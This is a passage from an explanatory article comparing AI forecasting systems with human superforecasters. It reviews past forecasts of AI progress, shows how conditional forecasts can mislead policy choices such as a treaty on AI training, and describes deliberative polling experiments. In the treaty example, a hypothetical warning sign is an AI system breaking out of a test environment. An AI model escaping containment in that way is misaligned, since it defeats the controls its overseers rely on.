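Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus considers it fair to use the uncorrected p-values for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute had singled out because it ranked so high on the same leaderboard.

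The copying objection therefore discredits much of the leaderboard but does not overturn the comparison at the top. The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's scores exceed what copying the prices would earn by 5.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the superforecasters. However, Cassi's system openly uses the price. In early 2026, its final check against the market improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when it trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

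Other evidence is less favourable to AI systems. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench and finds that newer models added no more information to the market price than older ones, while superforecasters added far more. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they were certain of a cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, and the Fed holds only about eight scheduled meetings a year.

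The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. New forecasts would replace the outdated baseline, but the complaint about teamwork would remain unless the organisers also let the superforecasters confer and update their forecasts.

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so that lucky answers on the 99 used for the comparison could not get a bot selected. It then combined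 each group's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the bot team's probability for the actual outcome and h is the human team's. Zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the outcome 80%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it 79%. Confident mistakes are very expensive under this rule, which is one reason why many bot makers forbid their systems to go above or below certain probabilities.

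| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals in the first year. The gap then almost vanished between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, a change much too large to attribute to chance. The change since spring could easily be chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.784 for that change and 0.935 for the professionals' remaining lead. The average gap in summer was the smallest yet, but the uncertainty around it is wider than in spring, and either side could be several points ahead.

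In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to have a larger margin when they won. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

Individual professionals are still stronger than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. By summer only four did, and bots held four of the top ten places. The gap between the teams was much smaller than the gap between individuals, so pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. Pooling only helps with good bots, however, as a team of all 274 entrants in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the professionals.

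Much of the improvement comes from better models. In the early seasons, a simple program running the newest model could finish in the top five. Scaffolds have since become more important, and in spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Some of the difference comes from reliability. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, one bot maker lost about $500 in prize money to a bug on a rare type of question.

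FutureEval avoids the outdated baseline that Good Judgment complained about, and the bots cannot copy the professionals' forecasts. But Metaculus combines the professionals' separate forecasts instead of having them work as a team. It also does not require entrants to update their forecasts as news comes in, so the contest leaves out something superforecasters did unusually well. Bots might gain even more than the professionals if updating counted, though, because they can check the news constantly.

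### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals on about fifty topical questions a season, though only people can win prizes. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes was in first place, with 661 points to the leading human's 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

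De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks they are close. One reason is their thorough research. Preseen's system read official results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia's elections, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville still compares the Cup to an exhibition match, and changes in the standings support his caution. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten midway through the summer, and the bot that had come third in spring had fallen to about fortieth.

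Trading profits are weaker evidence. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That may be accurate, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. A bot can also profit without having better judgment than a skilled person, by searching hundreds of small markets every week for obvious mistakes.

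### When AI forecasters read each other's work

Human forecasters did better in teams, and *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tests whether language models do too. Groups of three models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions that had already settled. Each model answered alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasoning, criticised them and answered again. The researchers compared the group's median forecast before and after the exchange.

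They varied who was in the group and what each member knew. Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro, and others of three copies of one model. Within each kind of group, the models either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. This gave four conditions:

| | Same information | Divided information |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Exchange helped | No significant gain |
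| Three copies of one model | No gain | No gain |

Where exchange helped, it cut the average log loss by 0.020, or about 4%. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The reduction equals 2 points in FutureEval's units, more than the professionals' lead in either 2026 season, and was in addition to the benefit of taking a median. But these questions were already settled, and nobody has shown that the gain would carry over to a live contest between strong bots.

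Copies of one model gain little, probably because they share the same training and make the same mistakes. Metaculus has also found little or no benefit in asking one model to play several personalities. The experiment is a weaker test of whether models can pool separate knowledge, one of the main reasons to put people in a team. The additional background information did not make the models more accurate in the first place, so they had nothing useful to pool.

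### Is there a ceiling?

AI forecasters may stop improving at about the level of the best human forecasters, or they may surpass it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect them to stop. Alexander quotes their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already near the limit of possible accuracy.

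The disagreement can be stated precisely using the formula for the expected Brier score, (f − p)² + p(1 − p), where f is the forecast and p is the probability that a perfect forecaster would give. When p is 70%, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and a person who says 60% averages 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that (f − p)² is already tiny for skilled people.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a related argument by Daniel Reeves, based on a 2010 study. The study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football games and 6% on films' box-office takings. Scott Alexander replies that football is a poor guide because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even. Markets' Brier scores for football were about 0.04 better than the score from always answering 50%. Metaculus's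 professional forecasters beat that baseline by about 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions, so geopolitics offers much more to predict.

Alexander guesses how much forecasting could still improve, using a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improves on the elite forecasting team Samotsvety as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. Alexander also draws a comparison with chess, where programs can now beat top players despite a handicap of more than two pawns. A similar lead in forecasting would mean a score of 85.

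Alexander converts these scores into probabilities. If a good prediction market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the three hypothetical AI systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. The conversion is rough, as Alexander admits, and depends partly on arithmetic done with AI help. Forecasting also may not resemble chess, since a chess program has complete information about the board.

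Alexander argues that even gains of 4 to 12 percentage points matter, because people rarely consult a market when they have no idea of the answer. They know that a probability is neither 10% nor 90%, and want to know whether it is nearer 55% or 75%. FutureEval's formula supports this. If an event happens, a forecaster who said 54%, 56% or 62% scores about 8, 11 or 22 points against a rival who said 50%. The professionals' leads over the bots in 2024 and 2025 covered roughly the same range, so if those leads were meaningful, similar leads for the bots would be too.

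The two sides therefore predict different results in the same contest. A bot team that beat the professionals by 8 points or more on geopolitical questions, season after season, would refute Narayanan and Kapoor. With about 100 questions per season, FutureEval could detect a lead of that size within a season or two, although only some of its questions are geopolitical. Confirming a 2-point lead would take several hundred questions. Alexander puts the chance that AI goes far beyond top humans at about 70%, and he expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

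A score that stays near zero would be harder to interpret, because the professionals use AI too. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. If both sides rely on the same models, they could improve together and stay level even when forecasting accuracy is far from a ceiling. To establish a ceiling, the organisers would also have to show that both teams had stopped improving on equally difficult questions while the underlying models kept getting better at other things.

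A fair test would also let the human forecasters work under their best conditions, in teams, with AI tools and with the chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment has proposed a contest with continual updating, several question formats and time horizons, and questions from real decision-makers. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already compares expert and crowd forecasts with those of three AI companies, including FutureSearch and Preseen, but it has expert forecasts for only six events. Tests over longer horizons will unavoidably take years. Some of the forecasts that superforecasters gave for ForecastBench's questions in July 2024 were for ten years ahead, and the organisers cannot score those until 2034.

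## The record of forecasts about AI, and forecasts of what a policy would do

A government thinking of delaying a training run needs to know how fast AI will improve if nobody intervenes, and what the delay would change. Most tournament questions are about other things, such as elections and prices. AI systems now forecast those roughly as well as top human forecasters do. Forecasts about AI itself have a worse record, and almost nobody has a record of predicting what a policy would do.

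*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) points out that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that writing them for a concept as vague as "artificial general intelligence" takes a lot of work. Organisers can ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes even more work, and forecasters may find near-identical questions dull.

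Small changes of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Businesses would need time to adopt the machines, but probably not 69 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median in a survey taken one year before.

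### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

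The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the third percentile of participants.

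Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two trivial algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend algorithm. The questions suited the algorithms, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

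AI did not change slowly. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

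The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the experts' advantage, because the four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. They largely happened because language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who doubted in 2022 that this would happen was going to miss all four questions.

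The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The results therefore do not show that the experts understood technology better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million.

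Short-run accuracy did not show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This was a weak test, since only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and someone who is good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Still, officials cannot yet use forecasters' scores to choose between one who thinks the risk is tiny and one who thinks it is large.

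More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### An expert panel and a question about mathematics

Since June 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 339 experts who answered its first three surveys were computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers found them through citation counts, leading conferences and lists of employers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

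Each monthly survey has five or six questions with background data and rules for settling them. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy, so they have some reason to report what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or about eight minutes per question. Superforecasters took about twice as long, which is still far less work than the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters did.

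Some groups of invited experts were more likely to take part than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. But reweighting would not correct the results if the laboratory employees who declined knew things that those who answered did not.

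In its second wave, in August and September 2025, the panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

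In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Almost nobody had expected this. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), just 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, although their question also required that AI find the solution independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish it.

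The most striking miss came months before AI solved a Millennium problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. One Millennium problem had been solved in about 25 years, a rate of 4% a year, so their forecast was barely above what someone who had never heard of AI might have said.

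The panel's low figure for 2027 is harder to interpret, because the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepted the solution. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years for the one problem it had already recognised as solved. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would therefore have required a published solution by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, one of Murphy's co-authors, explains that he said 2% for this reason, and was pleased to have found a rule that would let him go almost to zero and improve his Brier score.

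He was right about the question. The 2026 proof came too late for the 2027 deadline, so his forecast will probably score 0.0004, better than the 0.01 for someone who said 10%. But the forecast was accurate about the Clay Institute's procedures, and an official who read the 2% as the chance that AI would soon be able to solve a famous problem would have been badly misled. If the 5% forecast for 2026 depended on a similar rule, it may also have been a good forecast that was unhelpful to policymakers.

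Mayland's other answers suggest what the low forecasters missed. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had said early in 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Many panellists either did not mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk.

Other LEAP forecasts failed without any help from fine print. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030; Todd reports a score of 94% in September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 on a test of hard programming problems and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.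 (According to a commenter, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.)

In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

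The average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question was which scenario the panellists themselves would choose in 2030 as the best match, so the figure is a forecast of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism described in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Forecasters who came closer

A less eminent group did better. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people took part. The research organisation Epoch AI scored the results. Most participants were new to the field. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

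Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
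| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores went out of date while the survey was open, because OpenAI announced its o3 model. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, so people who answered after the announcement had an easier task than the table suggests.

The forecasters did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives those three forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

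Expecting fast progress does not seem to make people better forecasters. Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. The short horizon helped the AI Digest's readers, but it can't fully explain their accuracy, because the LEAP experts missed by a wide margin on questions that resolved just as soon. The readers may also have done better because they followed the benchmarks closely and were willing to assume that steep trends would continue.

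Todd's article compares forecasts from more groups with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months.

This evidence is useful, but it doesn't come from a scored contest. Company leaders make many public statements, seldom attach probabilities, and profit when people believe them. Todd also worked out the rule after the fact, and an event promised in six months that takes 18 has still taken three times as long as promised. The leaders' statements probably deserve more weight than many LEAP panellists gave them, since the leaders see unreleased models. An official would still be unwise to treat them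 as neutral forecasters.

Todd is equally critical of his own forecasts. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and had predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, a score it passed a year early.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, is one of the few prominent forecasts that overestimated the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July they revised this to about 75%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because AI was doing the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that, on this measure, the world was five months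 ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to fully replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's estimate, the whole group thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. So even the forecasters who expected such AI soonest had been surprised, and a policy based on their August forecast would have been out of date by November.

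### Why forecasts about AI have been too slow

One explanation is that forecasters relied on base rates that no longer applied. Many LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. But that rate was for human mathematicians, and it could not show how fast an AI system would solve the problems, particularly one whose developers could run thousands of copies.

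Expecting little change served forecasters well elsewhere. In the 2022 tournament, a forecast of no change beat most individual forecasters. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An agency that reacted to the record by predicting faster change on every question would have been wrong about jobs, hydrogen and public concern. That correction makes most sense for measures of what AI systems can do, where forecasters can extend an already steep trend.

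Alexander reports that some experts doubt there is anything to explain. People do remember and share the surprises, and Todd was writing a month after the biggest one. But the organisers of the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel fixed their benchmark questions in advance, so selection after the fact cannot explain the misses on those questions.

The sceptics' case is harder to dismiss when it rests on repeated underestimates of AI progress. One bad year proves little, because many questions can depend on the same trend. Suppose twenty questions all depend on whether a recent acceleration continues, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives that a 30% chance. In 30% of such cases, the forecasts will look far too slow on all twenty questions, even though the forecaster made no mistake. But three separate surprises of this kind in a row would have a probability of only about 3%, and forecasters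 have now underestimated AI's capabilities in the 2022 tournament and again in the LEAP surveys of 2025 and 2026. Bad luck is still possible, but it is no longer the most likely explanation.

Forecasters have also been slow to change their minds. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how steady progress looks early on. When a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and thinks his forecasts have been better since.

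The LEAP panel has changed its forecasts less. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its members forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards rank at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 of a level over those nine months, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39. Small revisions can be reasonable for a date that distant, but the panel also repeatedly made near-term forecasts that AI soon reached.

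An analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions from four platforms and found that forecasts generally matched how often the events happened in 12 subject areas. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts about AI could therefore be poorly calibrated even though forecasts are well calibrated on average.

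### When politics matters more than benchmarks

Better forecasts of AI's abilities may matter less than they used to. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI got them by expecting steep trends to continue, at a time when what happened depended mostly on technical progress. Since about the middle of 2026, politics has also begun to shape what happens. Forecasters can't predict from a graph whether the United States and China will negotiate, or how the public will react to a serious accident.

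Nardo's evidence comes mainly from *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering and later become agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as he described. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete as independent companies.

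Two scenarios with an author in common are a small sample. The argument also applies more to one set of forecasters than to forecasting as a whole. Superforecasters earned their name on political questions, mostly with deadlines within a year, but they have been the slowest group to anticipate progress in AI. The people with a good record on technology have a poor one on politics. An official could therefore ask technical specialists how likely a capability is, then ask superforecasters for a conditional forecast of what governments would do if it arrived.

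The LEAP organisers have started to ask such questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, and gave many of their risk estimates separately for different speeds of AI progress. The institute says this lets it identify only part of the extra risk from rapid progress. That caution is right, because a world with rapid progress may also differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation.

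### Conditional forecasts can mislead

An official choosing a policy usually wants a causal forecast rather than a conditional one. A causal forecast is the probability of an outcome if someone introduced the policy and changed nothing else beforehand. The two kinds of forecast can support opposite conclusions about a policy even when every number is correct.

Suppose governments are discussing a treaty to limit AI training, and there is a 30% chance of a warning sign, such as an AI system breaking out of a test environment. A warning would make governments much more likely to sign, and it would mean that AI was more dangerous than people had thought.

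| | Chance | Chance of a treaty | Accident risk with treaty | Accident risk without treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| No warning | 70% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The treaty reduces the risk in both rows. A forecaster asked "If governments sign the treaty, how likely is an accident?" should answer about 24%. The chance of a treaty is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the chance of both a treaty and an accident is 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.0755, and 0.0755 / 0.31 is about 0.24.

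The same calculation for a world without a treaty gives (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.1) / 0.69, or about 13%. An official who compared 24% with 13% would wrongly conclude that the treaty almost doubles the risk, when signing it is mostly a sign that the warning happened. The warning happened in about 77% of the cases with a treaty and about 9% of the cases without one.

A causal forecast keeps the chance of a warning at 30% in both calculations, since signing a treaty cannot change whether there was a warning before it. In symbols, where T is the treaty and w is whether the warning occurred:

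risk if governments sign = Σ P(w) × P(accident | T, w).

With the treaty, this gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 12.5%. Without it, the risk is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 6.5 percentage points.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's proposal to let betting markets choose policies. Because bets are called off when their condition fails, traders should bet on 24% and 13%, and a government that followed the prices would reject a treaty that works. The bias disappears if the market opens once everyone knows whether there has been a warning, because traders then compare 30% with 40%, or 5% with 10%. But traders must also know as much as the officials do. If officials have seen a secret report about a near-accident, traders will infer from the decision to sign that something is wrong, and the bias returns.

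Asking AI forecasters about many combinations of circumstances could help. Alexander describes a system that makes a separate forecast for each combination of warning signs, economic conditions and so on, then compares cases that differ only in the treaty. At least one company already tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, and forecasting each with and without the treaty takes 2,048 forecasts. No human team would make that many, but at the $1.40 per question that Metaculus found for good bots, the forecasts would cost about $2,900.

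A system can be cheap to run and still fail to account for the right circumstances. If it leaves out the warning, the original bias remains. Including too much is also a mistake. Suppose the treaty works by sending inspectors into data centres. If the system compares only cases with the same number of inspections, it removes the treaty's effect from the comparison and will estimate that the treaty does nothing. Somebody has to decide which circumstances come before the policy and which result from it, and a good Brier score on ordinary questions is not evidence of skill at this.

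### Testing AI systems on conditional and causal questions

Conditional forecasts are slow to score because each can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a hundred questions yield about ten scores. Prediction markets have done little with such questions, partly because organisers must refund the bets whenever the condition fails, and partly because, in Alexander's view, sports betting attracts more customers.

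Several companies already sell conditional forecasts from AI systems, but there is little evidence that these forecasts are good. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems, about a year before his November 2026 article, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the conditional ones. The experts he interviewed expect gradual improvement as models get better. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, and would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a new benchmark and expects results within a few months.

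Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a treaty. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival societies that trade, negotiate and fight. Researchers can save a game, change only one thing and run it forward as many times as they like.

Suppose the question is whether a peace treaty makes a city less likely to fall. The AI system first forecasts how often the city will fall with the treaty and without it. The researchers then load the saved game and play on from it many times with the treaty imposed, and many times without it. The difference in how often the city falls is the true causal effect, which they can compare with the forecast. They can also let the players decide whether to make peace, and then compare the games in which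 they made peace with those in which they did not. This gives the right answer to the conditional question, so the researchers can check whether the system confuses that question with the causal one.

The test needs many games to detect a small effect. If the true risks were 19% and 12.5%, as in the treaty example, 100 games of each kind would give a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a difference of 6.5. With 1,000 of each, the margin would be about three points.

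Alexander acknowledges that forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the real world, but he sees no obvious reason why the gap between a system's ordinary and causal forecasts should be very different in the two. One possible reason is that a game has fixed rules, which a system could learn, whereas a real government can react to a treaty in ways that nobody has seen before. A system that failed in *Freeciv* would be a poor adviser on treaties. Success would show that a system can distinguish the two kinds of question, but its forecasts of how the US or Chinese government would behave would still need their own track record.

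## Experiments on deliberation, with and without AI mediators

Even with a good forecast of what a treaty would do, people must still decide whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. No outcome can settle that, so researchers judge deliberation by its effects on the participants. They check what participants have learned, compare their changes of opinion with those in a control group that did not take part, check whether the new opinions last, and measure how far apart opposing camps are.

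Propaganda could produce good results on most of these tests, because people who hear a one-sided speech may learn some facts, change their minds and agree with each other more. The results therefore mean little unless the participants also heard good arguments from the other side.

### America in One Room

James Fishkin of Stanford University developed deliberative polling to meet this condition. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing materials that people with opposing views have checked, and discusses them in small groups with a neutral moderator. The groups question panels of experts who disagree with each other, and everyone then answers the questionnaire again in private. Unlike the members of a citizens' assembly, participants do not try to agree on recommendations.

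Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on a long weekend in September 2019 when 526 registered American voters met in Dallas. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters from the same national panel answered the questions at about the same times, but had no briefing and no discussion. To estimate the effect of the weekend, one subtracts the control group's change from the participants' change:

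effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where P and C are the average answers of participants and controls, before (1) and after (2). Democrats at the event, for example, began by rating their feelings towards Republicans at 19.5 degrees on a "thermometer" and ended at 32.6, a rise of 13.1. Democrats in the control group cooled by 0.7, so the estimated effect is 13.8. Republicans warmed towards Democrats by 14.9 on the same calculation.

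On 26 of the 47 proposals, the parties started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The gap between the parties narrowed on 22 of these. Some of the changes in support were very large:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
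| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
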